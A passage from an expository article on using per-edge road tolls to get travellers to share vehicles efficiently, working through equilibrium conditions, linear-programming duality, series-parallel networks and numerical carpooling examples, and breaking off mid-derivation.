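# Edge prices that lead agents to share limited network capacity in coalitions

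## The market for shared road capacity and what it must achieve

Capacity sharing in networks is a problem in market design, the part of economics that works out rules for trade and allocation. In a network such as a road system, each link can carry a limited number of vehicles, and each vehicle can carry several people. Suppose each vehicle pays a price for every link it uses, regardless of how many people it carries. Economists and operations researchers have studied whether such prices can lead self-interested travellers to fill the vehicles and spread them over the network in the way that gives travellers the greatest total benefit. They have worked mainly on carpooling, and the current theory dates from 2018.

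### Why seats go empty on full roads

A road can be full of vehicles while most of the seats on it are empty. A typical car has five seats and carries about one and a half people, according to US Department of Energy figures cited in *Congestion Pricing, Carpooling, and Commuter Welfare* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2025). *Carpooling and the Economics of Self-Driving Cars* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2018) cites census data showing that 76.4% of American commuters drove to work alone and 9.3% shared a car.

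Commuters in the queue have little reason to share cars. When two of them do, there is one less vehicle on the road and everyone behind them gains a little, but the two bear all the inconvenience of the detour, the wait, and the loss of freedom to leave when they like. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compare the situation to a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which everyone would do better if everyone shared, but each commuter prefers to drive alone whatever the others do. They admit that this exaggerates, since some people do share on free roads, and saving on fuel and parking gives them a reason to. Still, making carpooling easier does not by itself solve the problem, because on an unpriced road even a very small dislike of sharing is enough to keep the marginal commuter driving alone.

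People who use a busy road already lose time to delay, but passengers sharing a car cannot split that loss as they can split a toll. Two people in a car each lose half an hour in a half-hour jam, but they pay only $4 each when they share an $8 toll. The market relies on this difference, so it has to charge the toll per vehicle, because passengers could not split a toll charged to each of them.

### Edges, coalitions and the value of a trip

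An *edge* is one link of the network, such as the stretch of motorway between two exits. Edge $e$ has a travel time $d_e$ and a whole-number capacity $q_e$, the maximum number of vehicles that can use it. A *route* $r$ is a sequence of edges from the origin to the destination, and its travel time $d_r$ is the sum of the travel times on its edges. The travellers are *agents*. A *coalition* $b$ is the set of agents who share one vehicle, up to the number the vehicle holds. An agent who rides alone is a coalition of one. A *trip* $(b, r)$ is a coalition together with its route. All the gain from sharing comes from the fact that each trip takes up one unit of capacity on every edge of its route, regardless of the coalition's size.

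The travel time on an edge stays fixed as long as the number of vehicles is within capacity. Amin, Jaillet and Wu (2021), in *Efficient Carpooling and Toll Pricing for Autonomous Transportation*, describe this as an L-shaped cost, which is flat up to capacity and extremely high beyond it. This is fairly close to how traffic behaves on motorways. Ostrovsky and Schwarz quote measurements from 26,000 sensors under California's freeways showing that flow peaks at around 60 miles per hour, so a road can carry its largest load at nearly full speed. They concede that in cities speed falls more gradually as traffic builds up. A road authority can allow for this by declaring a capacity below the physical one, without changing the rest of the model. It can also allow for the time of day by treating the same stretch of road at two different times as two edges.

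How much an agent values a trip depends on three things: getting there, the time it takes, and the company. Amin, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for Capacity Sharing in Networks*, put this into a formula. When all agents dislike sharing equally, the value to agent $m$ of riding in coalition $b$ on route $r$ is

$$v_{m,r}(b) = \alpha_m - \beta_m d_r - \big(\Delta\alpha(|b|) + \Delta\beta(|b|)\, d_r\big).$$

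Here $\alpha_m$ is the monetary value the agent places on arriving, $\beta_m$ is what the agent would pay to save one unit of travel time, and $|b|$ is the number of people in the vehicle. The bracket is the *sharing disutility*, the loss from having company. It has a fixed part, $\Delta\alpha$, which might represent walking to a meeting point, and a part $\Delta\beta$ that accrues with every unit of time spent in the shared vehicle. Both are zero for someone who rides alone and grow with the size of the coalition, and each extra companion adds at least as much disutility as the one before. In the general version of the model, both terms also depend on the agent, so one person may mind company more than another.

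The total value of a trip, $V_r(b)$, is the sum of $v_{m,r}(b)$ over the members of the coalition.

The model makes some simplifications. Riders care only about how many companions they have, not who those companions are. In the 2021 formula, the disutility was entirely proportional to travel time, with no fixed part. As a description of driving, the model seems to me least realistic in its treatment of running costs. In 2021 Amin and colleagues charged each trip for fuel and wear in proportion to the number of riders, and the 2026 version drops these costs altogether.

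Either way, two people sharing one car spend as much on fuel as they would in two cars. Sharing a real car does save fuel, but this assumption makes the toll the only expense that sharing reduces, which isolates the effect under study.

### Four agents and a bridge

In a small example, a bridge takes 0.5 units of time to cross and has room for two vehicles. The road then forks. The fast road takes another 0.5, for a total of 1, and the slow road takes another 2.5, for a total of 3. Each has room for one vehicle. A vehicle holds two people, and anyone who shares loses 1, whichever route they take ($\Delta\alpha(2) = 1$ and $\Delta\beta(2) = 0$).

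Four agents want to travel. A has $\alpha = 13$ and $\beta = 3$, so riding alone is worth $13 - 3 \times 1 = 10$ to A on the fast route and $13 - 3 \times 3 = 4$ on the slow one. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Agent | α | β | Fast, alone | Slow, alone | Fast, shared | Slow, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
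| D | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With no tolls, all four choose to take the fast route alone, because each prefers that to every other option in their row. Four vehicles therefore head for a bridge that can take two and a road that can take one.

Suppose a planner hands out the space but nobody shares. Two people can travel, one on each road. The best choice is to send A by the fast road and C by the slow one, for a total of $10 + 5 = 15$, while B and D stay at home. Sending B instead of C by the slow road gives 14.

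If people share, there is a seat for everyone. Ignoring capacity, all four would get a total of $4 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 16$ by travelling alone on the slow route. Sharing reduces each agent's value by 1, which leaves 12. Two of them can move to the fast route, which saves each of them two units of time. The saving is worth $2\beta$, which is 6 to A, 4 to B, and 2 each to C and D. So A and B should take the fast route, and the total is $12 + 6 + 4 = 22$. The trip shared by A and B is worth $9 + 7 = 16$, and the one shared by C and D is worth $4 + 2 = 6$.

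If D stayed at home, C would ride alone on the slow road and get 5, for a total of 21. D's trip adds 2 and reduces C's value by 1, so it raises the total to 22, though C would prefer that D stayed at home. A planner who knew everyone's preferences could impose the outcome worth 22, but the market has to reach it through prices, among people who are free to refuse.

### The four conditions

An outcome of the market has three parts: an allocation $x$, which lists the trips that happen; a payment $p_m$ from each agent; and a price $\tau_e \geq 0$ on each edge. The entry $x_r(b)$ is 1 if coalition $b$ travels by route $r$ and 0 if it does not. An allocation is feasible if no agent is in more than one trip and no edge carries more vehicles than it has room for:

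$$\sum_{r}\sum_{b \ni m} x_r(b) \leq 1 \ \text{ for every agent } m, \qquad \sum_{b}\sum_{r \ni e} x_r(b) \leq q_e \ \text{ for every edge } e.$$

An agent's utility $u_m$ is the value of the agent's trip minus the payment. An agent who stays at home and pays nothing has a utility of zero. Amin and colleagues call a feasible outcome a *market equilibrium* if it meets four conditions.

*Individual rationality* requires that nobody ends up worse off than at home:

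$$u_m \geq 0 \ \text{ for every agent } m.$$

Agents would drop out if they had to pay more than their trip was worth to them. For example, D's seat beside C on the slow road is worth 2 to D. If D had to pay 3, D would not join, and C would have to pay the whole toll.

*Stability* is the most demanding of the four. It requires that no set of agents could do better in total by making some other trip at the going prices:

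$$\sum_{m \in b} u_m \geq V_r(b) - \sum_{e \in r} \tau_e \ \text{ for every coalition } b \text{ and route } r.$$

The right side is the total that coalition $b$ could get from route $r$ after paying the tolls, and the left side is what its members already have. If the right side were larger, the members could divide the difference so that each of them gained, and they would leave their present vehicles. The condition covers single agents who would rather ride alone, existing coalitions that would rather take another route, and strangers who would rather ride together. It applies whether or not the other route has room. Agents assume that they can have any route at the posted price, so the prices alone must limit the number of vehicles.

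Zero tolls fail here because A gets 9 when sharing a vehicle with B on the fast road but would get 10 alone. If the fast route costs $T$ in tolls and A pays $p_A$ of it, A gets $9 - p_A$ in the shared vehicle and $10 - T$ alone, so A stays if $T - p_A$ is at least 1. Since $T - p_A$ is B's share of the toll, A will share with B as long as B pays at least as much as the nuisance B causes A. The same condition applies to B, so each must pay at least 1, and the two will stay together only if the toll is at least 2.

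*Budget balance* ties the payments to the prices. The members of a coalition together pay exactly the tolls on their route, and agents who do not travel pay nothing:

$$x_r(b) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \sum_{m \in b} p_m = \sum_{e \in r} \tau_e.$$

This condition rules out an arrangement that survives only because an outsider covers a shortfall. Because it is an equality, it also rules out a middleman who collects more than the tolls and keeps the difference. Ostrovsky and Schwarz use a looser version, in which payments must at least cover the tolls and the running costs of the car. Neither version specifies how the members divide the bill. A and B may split it in any way the other conditions allow, and there are usually many.

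*Market clearing* requires that an edge with spare capacity is free:

$$\sum_{b}\sum_{r \ni e} x_r(b) < q_e \ \Rightarrow\ \tau_e = 0.$$

Without this condition, the bridge could have a toll of 20. Nobody would travel, because the most valuable trip in the example, A and B on the fast road, is worth only 16. The other three conditions would still hold, since nobody pays anything, nobody is worse off than at home, and no coalition can gain by setting out. But the total value would be 0, when it could have been 22. The condition rules out this outcome because the bridge is empty but has a toll. It also distinguishes the market's tolls from those a profit-seeking owner would choose. Ostrovsky and Schwarz warn that selling the roads to operators who may charge what they like would not work, because the tolls that raise the most revenue can be very different from those that make the best use of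 the road.

### Why an equilibrium gives the best total

Ostrovsky and Schwarz proved that an outcome that meets all the conditions has the highest total value of all feasible allocations, although no single condition states this. The proof is short and shows where each condition is used.

No rival allocation has a higher total value than an equilibrium. By stability, each trip in a rival allocation is worth at most its members' equilibrium utilities plus the tolls on its route. We can add these bounds over all the rival trips and include the utilities of agents who do not travel, which are at least zero by individual rationality. Since no edge carries more vehicles than its capacity, the rival's total value is at most the sum of all agents' equilibrium utilities plus, for each edge, its price times its capacity. The equilibrium's total value equals this bound, because budget balance divides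 that value between the agents' utilities and the tolls, and market clearing fills every edge with a positive price, so the tolls collected on each edge equal its price times its capacity.

For the four agents, any equilibrium must therefore put A and B on the fast road and C and D on the slow one. Tolls of 2 on the bridge and 4 on the fast road are enough to keep them there.

The theorem implies that a toll can be a plain sum of prices on edges, with no discount for long journeys or particular routes, and need not depend on how many people are in the car. Ostrovsky and Schwarz conclude that more complicated tolls would bring no economic gain. That is right where an equilibrium exists, but the theorem does not guarantee that one does. Its measure of success is the sum of values in money, so a gain of one dollar counts the same for a rich commuter as for a poor one. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note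 that a discount for shared cars might be justified if the authority cares who gains and people with lower incomes are more likely to share.

### Where the proposal came from

Michael Ostrovsky of Stanford and Michael Schwarz, who began the work as chief scientist of the navigation company Waze, proposed this market in their 2018 paper. A road authority sets a price for each road segment, charging only where the segment is full. Riders then form whatever coalitions they like and split the costs as they please, so the authority does not have to match them.

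The paper focuses on self-driving cars, partly because they would make it cheap to collect tolls and match riders, and partly because everyone in a self-driving car is a passenger, whereas an ordinary carpool has to match riders with a driver. The paper argues that the results carry over to ordinary carpools with small changes. They do not carry over to taxis or services like Uber, because the model needs each trip to have a cost of its own. A professional driver's waiting time costs money, so the cost of one trip depends on how soon the next one begins.

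The same paper describes the problem that the later work focused on. Suppose 101 commuters want to go from one town to another on a road with plenty of room. A car holds two, a trip costs $10 per car, and sharing costs each person $2 in inconvenience. Sharing therefore costs each person $7 in total, compared with $10 for driving alone, so everybody wants a partner. But 101 is odd, so someone is left over. That commuter can offer to pay $6 of the $10 to lure someone out of an existing pair, and the person who loses a partner can then do the same to another pair, so no arrangement is stable.

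Ostrovsky and Schwarz responded by allowing fractions of trips. They proved that an equilibrium with fractional trips always exists and is efficient, and they suggested using a whole allocation close to it, which here is fifty pairs and one person alone. The loss is slight with 101 commuters, but the paper gives no general bound on it, and a road authority cannot schedule half a trip.

In 2021, Saurabh Amin, Patrick Jaillet and Manxi Wu, then all at MIT, studied when an equilibrium with whole trips exists and whether it can be computed in a reasonable time. They found conditions on the shape of the network and on the agents' dislike of sharing that guarantee both. They also described how such a market might run in practice, with agents reporting their preferences to a neutral platform that assigns the trips, collects the payments and passes the tolls on to the authority. Haripriya Pulyassary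 of Cornell joined them for the next version, *Market Design for Dynamic Pricing and Pooling in Capacitated Networks* (Amin, Jaillet and colleagues, 2023), in which agents choose when to leave as well as whom to ride with, and are worse off if they arrive late. The journal version followed in February 2026.

By then Amin and colleagues were presenting the theory as one about networks in general. Besides carpooling, they name freight, where on-demand shipping services could combine deliveries and plan routes so that fewer vehicles carry the same goods. The model fits freight fairly well, with consignments as agents and a lorry as the shared vehicle, but their numerical application is a carpool market on the highways of the San Francisco Bay Area.

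## Checking whether prices on edges can support the best allocation

Any equilibrium gives the highest total value of all feasible allocations. But the 101 commuters have no equilibrium, so a road authority needs a way to check in advance whether suitable prices exist. Linear programming provides an exact test by comparing the total value of the best allocation with the highest total possible if trips could happen in fractions. Prices on edges can support the best whole allocation exactly when allowing fractions would not raise the total, and the same calculation then produces those prices.

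### The planner's problem

A planner who knew everyone's preferences would look for the feasible allocation with the highest total value:

$$\max_{x} \ \sum_{b}\sum_{r} V_r(b)\, x_r(b)$$

As before, no agent may be in more than one trip and no edge may carry more vehicles than its capacity. Each $x_r(b)$ must also be 0 or 1, which makes this an integer program. Its *linear relaxation* keeps the limits on agents and edges but requires only that $x_r(b) \geq 0$. A trip can then happen to the extent of one half, say. It takes up half a unit of capacity on each edge of its route and half of each member's single allowance of travel, and it yields half its value. (In the 2026 paper, Amin and colleagues print the relaxed capacity constraint with a sum over all routes. The sum should cover only the routes through edge $e$, as it does in their 2021 version.)

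Every whole allocation is also feasible in the relaxation, so the best total in the relaxation is at least as high as the planner's. The *integrality gap* is the difference between these two totals.

### Where the prices come from

One can prove that 22 is the best total for the four agents at the bridge by finding an upper bound of 22 on the total of any allocation. The allocations can't all be checked individually, because there are infinitely many once fractional ones are included.

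Put a value $u_m$ on each agent's allowance of travel and a value $\tau_e$ on each unit of capacity on edge $e$. A trip uses up the allowances of its members and one unit of capacity on every edge of its route. Suppose that, for every possible trip, the values of these ingredients add up to at least the value of the trip. Then no allocation can be worth more than all the ingredients in existence, which are one allowance per agent and $q_e$ units of each edge. The *dual* program looks for the lowest ceiling of this kind:

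$$\min_{u,\,\tau \geq 0} \ \sum_{m} u_m + \sum_{e} q_e \tau_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in b} u_m + \sum_{e \in r} \tau_e \geq V_r(b) \ \text{ for every } b \text{ and } r.$$

The constraint is the market's stability condition with the tolls moved to the other side, and $u_m \geq 0$ is individual rationality. So the dual variables satisfy the same inequalities as the agents' utilities and the edge prices in an equilibrium. For a small increase in capacity on edge $e$, $\tau_e$ measures how much the best fractional total would rise per unit added. If the edge has unused capacity, adding more would not raise the total, so $\tau_e$ is zero.

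Suppose the tolls for the four agents are 2 on the bridge, 4 on the fast road and 0 on the slow road, so the fast route costs 6 and the slow route 2. Let the utilities be 6 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. Four single agents and six pairs, each with two possible routes, give 20 inequalities to check. All of them hold, some with equality. For example, A and C would get $9 + 6 - 6 = 9$ by sharing the fast route, which equals their current combined utility. The ceiling is the sum of the utilities, 14, plus $2 \times 2$ for the bridge and 4 for the fast road, for a total of 22. The planner's allocation reaches 22, so it is the best possible, even among fractional allocations, and the integrality gap is zero.

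### Why the test is exact

Take any feasible allocation $x$, whole or fractional, and any values $u$ and $\tau$ that satisfy the dual constraints. Then

$$\sum_{b,r} V_r(b)\,x_r(b) \ \leq\ \sum_{b,r} x_r(b)\Big(\sum_{m \in b} u_m + \sum_{e \in r}\tau_e\Big) \ \leq\ \sum_m u_m + \sum_e q_e\tau_e.$$

The first inequality applies the dual constraint to each trip. The second holds because no agent travels more than once and no edge carries more than its capacity. The two ends are equal exactly when neither step loses anything, and this comes down to three requirements, which mathematicians call *complementary slackness*:

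- every trip that happens, even in part, is worth exactly its members' utilities plus its tolls;
- every agent with a positive utility travels in full;
- every edge with a positive price is full.

By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, optimal solutions of the relaxation and its dual always meet these requirements, so their totals are equal.

Suppose the market has an equilibrium. Its utilities and prices satisfy the dual constraints by individual rationality and stability, so they give an upper bound on the total value of any solution to the relaxation. By budget balance and market clearing, the equilibrium's total value equals this bound, as shown in the proof that equilibria are efficient. The equilibrium allocation is therefore an optimal integer solution to the relaxation.

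Now suppose instead that the relaxation has a whole optimal solution $x^*$. Take any optimal solution $(u^*, \tau^*)$ of the dual, post $\tau^*$ as the tolls, and charge each agent the value of the agent's trip minus $u^*_m$:

$$p^*_m = \sum_r\sum_{b \ni m} v_{m,r}(b)\,x^*_r(b) - u^*_m.$$

The dual constraints ensure individual rationality and stability. Each trip's value equals its members' utilities plus its tolls, so the members' payments add up to the tolls. Anyone who does not travel has zero utility and therefore pays nothing. Every edge with a positive price is full, so the market clears. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium.

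An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the relaxation has an integer optimal solution, meaning that the integrality gap is zero. Amin and colleagues present this as a standard result and cite Rakesh Vohra's 2011 textbook on mechanism design.

It also strengthens the efficiency theorem of Ostrovsky and Schwarz by showing that an equilibrium is at least as good as every fractional allocation, not only every whole one. Equilibria can fail to exist because this standard is demanding.

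The argument does not depend on the formula for sharing disutility. As Amin and colleagues noted in 2021, it holds for arbitrary trip values, so the test still works if riders care who their companions are. Ostrovsky and Schwarz's version is already very general, since a trip can specify the type of car and who gets which seat, but it needs a price on every full edge. They warn that if the authority can charge on only some roads and others are congested, efficient tolls may have to be more complicated.

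Three facts about equilibria follow easily. If several allocations are equally good for the planner, the same prices support all of them, because any whole optimum can be paired with any dual optimum. Nobody is paid to travel, at least in the model of Amin and colleagues. If an agent dropped out of a coalition, the others could still make the trip and would lose nothing, so stability already gives them at least what they would have after paying the whole toll themselves. The agent's own payment therefore cannot be negative. Finally, a route that people use never costs more than a faster one, because otherwise its passengers would switch and save both time and money. Amin and colleagues drew this last conclusion in 2021, and the example is consistent with it, since the fast route costs 6 and the slow one 2.

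The relaxation has one variable for each trip, though, so it can be enormous. Four agents in two-seat vehicles can form only ten coalitions, but a thousand agents in five-seat cars can form more than eight trillion, and each coalition could take any route. Writing out and solving a program that large is impractical, so it helps to know conditions that guarantee a whole-number solution without solving it.

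### The economy with fractional trips

The relaxation always has an optimal solution, because the set of feasible allocations is bounded and contains at least the allocation in which everyone stays at home. The dual therefore has an optimal solution too, and complementary slackness gives fractional versions of the four market conditions. So an equilibrium with fractional trips always exists.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz reached the same result with a different proof that makes the economics easier to see. They imagined a second market in which "trip organizers" buy riders and road space. Each possible trip has two organisers who would like to run it. An organiser needs all the ingredients in equal measure. Half of every rider and half a unit of every road segment are enough to run half the trip, and any surplus of one ingredient is useless. Because organisers may buy fractions, if two purchases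 are equally good for an organiser, every mixture of them is equally good too. This let Ostrovsky and Schwarz use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that some set of prices balances supply and demand. If organisers could buy only whole riders, these mixtures would not be available and the proof would fail.

Each trip has two would-be organisers, but there are only enough riders for one. If one organiser made a profit, the other would bid for the same riders, so profits are zero and the prices of the trip's riders and road segments add up to its whole value. A rider's price in the imaginary market becomes that rider's utility in the real one, and a road segment's price becomes its toll.

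In the example of the 101 commuters, each bears a cost of \$7 when sharing and \$10 when driving alone. In the fractional equilibrium everyone always shares, for a total of \$707. For example, 49 ordinary pairs can form while the remaining three commuters form all three possible pairs, each with weight one half. The best whole allocation has fifty pairs and one commuter alone, for a total of $50 \times 14 + 10 = 710$ dollars. The integrality gap is therefore \$3, which is also how much worse off the commuter who drives alone is than in the fractional equilibrium.

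The three commuters can't achieve the fractional allocation by taking turns to pair up, because one of them would still drive alone each day. A rota or lottery only averages whole allocations, and that average can never be worth more than the best of them, so neither can close the gap.

### Two conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Amin and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if the network is *series-parallel* and all agents have the same sharing disutility, so that $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ depend on the size of the coalition but not on the agent. Agents can still differ in how much they value arriving and how much they value their time. The first condition ensures that one division of capacity among the routes is optimal whatever coalitions form, and the second ensures that those routes can be filled optimally without using fractions of coalitions.

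The theorem applies to the basic model, in which everyone has the same origin and destination and the toll is the only expense that sharing reduces. The restriction on expenses matters, because the 101 commuters have no equilibrium even though they travel along a single road, the simplest series-parallel network, and all dislike sharing equally.

The reason is the \$10 that each car costs to run. The first person in a car adds the value of one journey minus \$10, while the second adds the value of one journey minus \$4, for the \$2 of inconvenience to each of them. The second passenger is thus worth more than the first, so leaving a passenger without a partner wastes value. A toll does not have this effect, because it is a transfer to the authority and does not change the value of a trip. Amin and colleagues leave out running costs per vehicle, and their theorem would be false if these were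 included. The problem is limited to quiet roads. Where the toll would exceed the running cost anyway, the authority can reduce the toll by the running cost, so that each vehicle costs its passengers the same as before.

### Recognising a series-parallel network

A single edge is a series-parallel network. Every other series-parallel network is made by joining two smaller ones, either end to end or side by side with a common start and a common finish. One can test a network by reversing this construction. Two edges that run side by side between the same two junctions merge into one, as do the two edges at any junction between the origin and the destination that has just one edge coming in and one going out. If repeating these merges leaves a single edge, the network is series-parallel. In the bridge example, the fast and slow roads merge into one edge, which then merges with the bridge.

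The simplest network that fails has two roads from the origin to the destination and a cross-link between them. This *Wheatstone network* has the shape of an electrical circuit used to measure resistance. Let $e_1$ followed by $e_2$ form the upper road, $e_3$ followed by $e_4$ form the lower road, and $e_5$ run from the middle of the upper road to the middle of the lower one. No two edges join the same pair of junctions, and each middle junction has three edges, so no edges can be merged.

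Igal Milchtaich's 2006 paper, *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, shows that a network is series-parallel exactly when it has no Wheatstone network embedded in it, meaning that you can't build it from a Wheatstone network by adding edges, dividing edges or lengthening the ends. In 2021, Amin and colleagues used an equivalent test that is often the quickest to apply to a map. It treats every road as two-way, and the network fails if two sensible routes use the same road in opposite directions. The Wheatstone network fails because one driver could take the cross-link from the upper road to the lower, and another from the lower to the upper.

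Milchtaich found that Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower, can occur only on networks that contain this shape. In his example, $e_1$ and $e_4$ each take $1 + 6x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of the traffic using the edge, and $e_2$ and $e_3$ each take $15 + 2x$. If the cross-link also takes $1 + 6x$, every driver uses it, and the journey takes 21 minutes. If the link closes, half the traffic takes each route, and the journey takes 20. The paradox cannot arise in the capacity market, where travel times are fixed, but the same cross-link can make an equilibrium impossible.

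Most real road maps fail the test. Two parallel streets connected by a side street are enough to make a Wheatstone network, and any street grid contains many of these. But the two conditions are sufficient, not necessary. For example, if every edge of a Wheatstone network has enough capacity for everyone to travel alone by the quickest route, doing so with no tolls is an equilibrium. When a network fails the test, the theorem does not apply, and whether prices exist depends on the specific numbers, such as edge capacities.

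### Three agents on a Wheatstone network

Amin and colleagues show that the condition on the network cannot simply be dropped, using an example with three identical agents who do not mind sharing at all. Edges $e_1$ to $e_4$ have room for one vehicle each, and the cross-link $e_5$ has room for four. Each vehicle holds two people. Edges $e_1$ and $e_4$ take 1 unit of time, $e_2$ and $e_3$ take 2, and the cross-link takes 0.2. Each agent has $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, so a journey is worth 6 minus the time it takes.

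| Route | Edges | Time | Value to one agent | Value to a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | $e_1$, $e_2$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Middle | $e_1$, $e_5$, $e_4$ | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Lower | $e_3$, $e_4$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The middle route is the quickest, but a vehicle that takes it uses up both $e_1$ and $e_4$, which blocks the other two routes. Only two people can then travel, for a total of 7.6. If one vehicle takes the upper route and another takes the lower, with two people in one and one in the other, all three can travel and the total rises to 9.

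A fractional allocation has a higher total value. Agents 1 and 2 take the upper route, agents 2 and 3 the middle route, and agents 1 and 3 the lower route, and each trip has weight one half. Each agent then travels once in total, $e_1$ and $e_4$ are exactly full, and the total value is $3 + 3.8 + 3 = 9.8$. No fractional allocation can exceed this, because prices of 1.6 on $e_1$ and $e_4$ and zero on the other edges, with a utility of 2.2 for each agent, satisfy every dual constraint and give an upper bound of $3 \times 2.2 + 2 \times 1.6 = 9.8$. The integrality gap is 0.8, so there is no equilibrium.

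An equilibrium would have to support an allocation worth 9. To see why prices fail to do this, suppose agents 1 and 2 share the upper route and agent 3 rides alone on the lower one. Let the tolls on the two routes be $T_U$ and $T_L$.

Agent 3 has a spare seat and a utility of $3 - T_L$. If agent 1 or agent 2 took that seat, the new pair would have a combined utility of $6 - T_L$, which is 3 more than agent 3 has alone. Agents 1 and 2 will therefore stay where they are only if each already has a utility of at least 3. Their combined utility is $6 - T_U$, so the upper route must be free. Agent 3 could then ride alone on the upper route and get 3, so the lower route must be free too.

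All three agents now have a utility of 3. Any two of them could take the middle route, which is worth 7.6 to a pair, more than their current total of 6. To stop them, the middle route must cost at least 1.6. Its edges $e_1$ and $e_4$ are free because they belong to routes that competition for the spare seat has made free, so the cross-link alone would have to cost at least 1.6. But nobody uses the cross-link, so market clearing requires its price to be zero, and no edge prices can stop the pair from switching.

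At the dual prices, 1.6 on $e_1$ and $e_4$, the two agents on the upper route would have 2.2 each, but agent 3 would have only 1.4. This shortfall of 0.8 again equals the gap. With a fourth identical agent, each route would carry a pair, everyone would have 2.2, and the same prices would be an equilibrium, even though the network would still not be series-parallel.

The 2021 version of the example uses different numbers, and prices fail in a different way. The cross-link takes no time, and a journey is worth 5 to each agent on the middle route and 3 on the others. The best whole allocation sends a pair by the middle route for a total of 10 and leaves the third agent at home, while the best fractional total is 11. If either traveller kept any gain, the agent at home would take their place, so the toll must be the full 10. The upper and lower routes must each cost at least 6 to keep pairs off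 them. Their outer edges, $e_2$ and $e_3$, are empty and therefore free, so $e_1$ and $e_4$ must each cost at least 6. The middle route uses both, so it would cost at least 12, which is more than the 10 the trip is worth.

### Twelve agents on two parallel roads

In the other example from Amin and colleagues, the network is simple and agents differ in how much they dislike sharing. Two parallel roads each have room for one vehicle and take 1 unit of time to travel, and a vehicle holds six people. Six tolerant agents each have $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 1/6$ and lose 0.25 per companion, or 0.5 per companion when the vehicle is full. The other six agents are fussy. Each has $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 0.5$, loses 2 per companion, and will not share with more than three others at any price.

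The vehicles that matter have the following values.

| People in the vehicle | Value |
|---|---|
| 4 fussy | 374 |
| 3 fussy, 1 tolerant | 329.58 |
| 2 fussy, 2 tolerant | 285.17 |
| 6 tolerant | 284 |

Fussy agents add more value to a vehicle than tolerant ones, and the best vehicle holds four of them. If fractions are allowed, the six fussy agents fill one and a half such vehicles, with three different groups of four each traveling to the extent of one half. The six tolerant agents fill the remaining half of a vehicle. The total value is $1.5 \times 374 + 0.5 \times 284 = 703$. Prices of 284 on each road, with utilities of 22.5 for each fussy agent and zero for each tolerant one, also give a ceiling of 703, so this is the best fractional allocation.

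The best plan without fractions puts three fussy agents and one tolerant agent in each vehicle, for a total of about 659.17. Putting four fussy agents in one vehicle and two of each kind in the other gives the same total. The gap between this total and that of the best fractional plan is about 43.83, and there is no equilibrium.

These figures differ from the paper's, which are 662.5 for the fractional allocation and 621 for the best whole one. Neither total follows from the printed parameters. The whole allocation the paper names, with six tolerant agents on one road and four fussy ones on the other, is worth 658, just below the best. The conclusion is the same, and the corrected gap is slightly larger.

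The prices fail because one group of agents pushes the toll up and another pushes it down. Suppose each vehicle carries three fussy agents and one tolerant agent, while four other tolerant agents stay home with a utility of zero. Any of those four would replace a tolerant traveller for even the smallest gain, so the two tolerant travellers must also have a utility of zero. All six tolerant agents could fill a vehicle worth 284, so each road must cost at least 284 to stop them.

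The fussy agents need a much lower toll. The two roads are identical, so they must have the same toll, $T$. The three fussy agents in each vehicle have $329.58 - T$ between them. If the four worst-off fussy agents formed their own vehicle, they would have $374 - T$. To give them no reason to do so, four-thirds of $329.58 - T$ must be at least $374 - T$, which requires a toll of at most about 196. The toll must also be above 284, so no toll meets both requirements.

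This happens because agents with different attitudes to company can be worth more together than separately. For example, three tolerant agents and one fussy agent are worth 240.75 in a vehicle. If one more tolerant agent becomes available, the vehicle gains nothing, because the fussy agent will not ride with four others and is too valuable to leave behind. If three more become available at once, leaving the fussy agent behind and filling the vehicle with six tolerant ones raises the value by 43.25 to 284. Amin and colleagues proved that when everyone has the same sharing disutility, the availability of other agents never makes an extra agent worth more to a vehicle.

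## Choosing routes and forming coalitions

Even on a series-parallel network where all agents have the same sharing disutility, the linear relaxation is too large to solve directly, so Amin and colleagues split the problem in two. They first divide the network's capacity among the routes without considering the agents, then decide who rides with whom in the vehicles that this capacity allows.

### Filling the quickest routes first

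The first step is a greedy algorithm, meaning one that takes the best option available at each stage and never revises it:

1. Find the quickest route that still has spare capacity on every edge.
2. Give that route as many vehicles as its tightest edge can still take.
3. Subtract that number from the spare capacity of every edge on the route.
4. Repeat until no route with spare capacity connects the origin to the destination.

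The output is a whole number $k^*_r$ for each route $r$, where $k^*_r$ is the number of *slots* on that route. Each slot is room for one vehicle, and so for one coalition.

In the bridge example, the algorithm starts with the fast route. The bridge has room for two vehicles, but the fast road has room for only one, so the route gets one slot. This fills the fast road and leaves one unit of capacity on the bridge. The slow route is now the quickest one left, so it gets that unit. The algorithm then stops, with one slot on each route.

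### Why the same slots suit any set of coalitions

One would expect the best division of capacity to depend on who is travelling. To see why it doesn't, separate the part of a trip's value that depends on the route from the part that does not:

$$V_r(b) = a(b) - g(b)\,d_r, \qquad g(b) = \sum_{m \in b}\big(\beta_m + \Delta\beta(|b|)\big).$$

Here $a(b)$ combines the value of arriving and the fixed part of the sharing disutility, and $g(b)$ is the amount the whole coalition would pay to save one unit of time. Once the coalitions have formed, the routes affect the total only through the time costs $g(b)\,d_r$.

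For a given set of slots, the coalitions with the highest $g$ should get the fastest ones. If coalition $b$ is on a slower route than $b'$ although $g(b) > g(b')$, swapping them raises the total by the difference in travel time multiplied by $g(b) - g(b')$. The coalition of A and B has a $g$ of 5, and the coalition of C and D has a $g$ of 2. If C and D take the fast route and A and B take the slow one, the total is 16. Swapping them adds $(3-1) \times (5-2) = 6$, for a total of 22.

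A different set of slots might still be better. To rule this out, number the coalitions from the highest $g$ to the lowest, and let $D_i$ be the combined travel time of the first $i$ vehicles. With $n$ coalitions, and $g(b_{n+1})$ set to zero, the total time cost is

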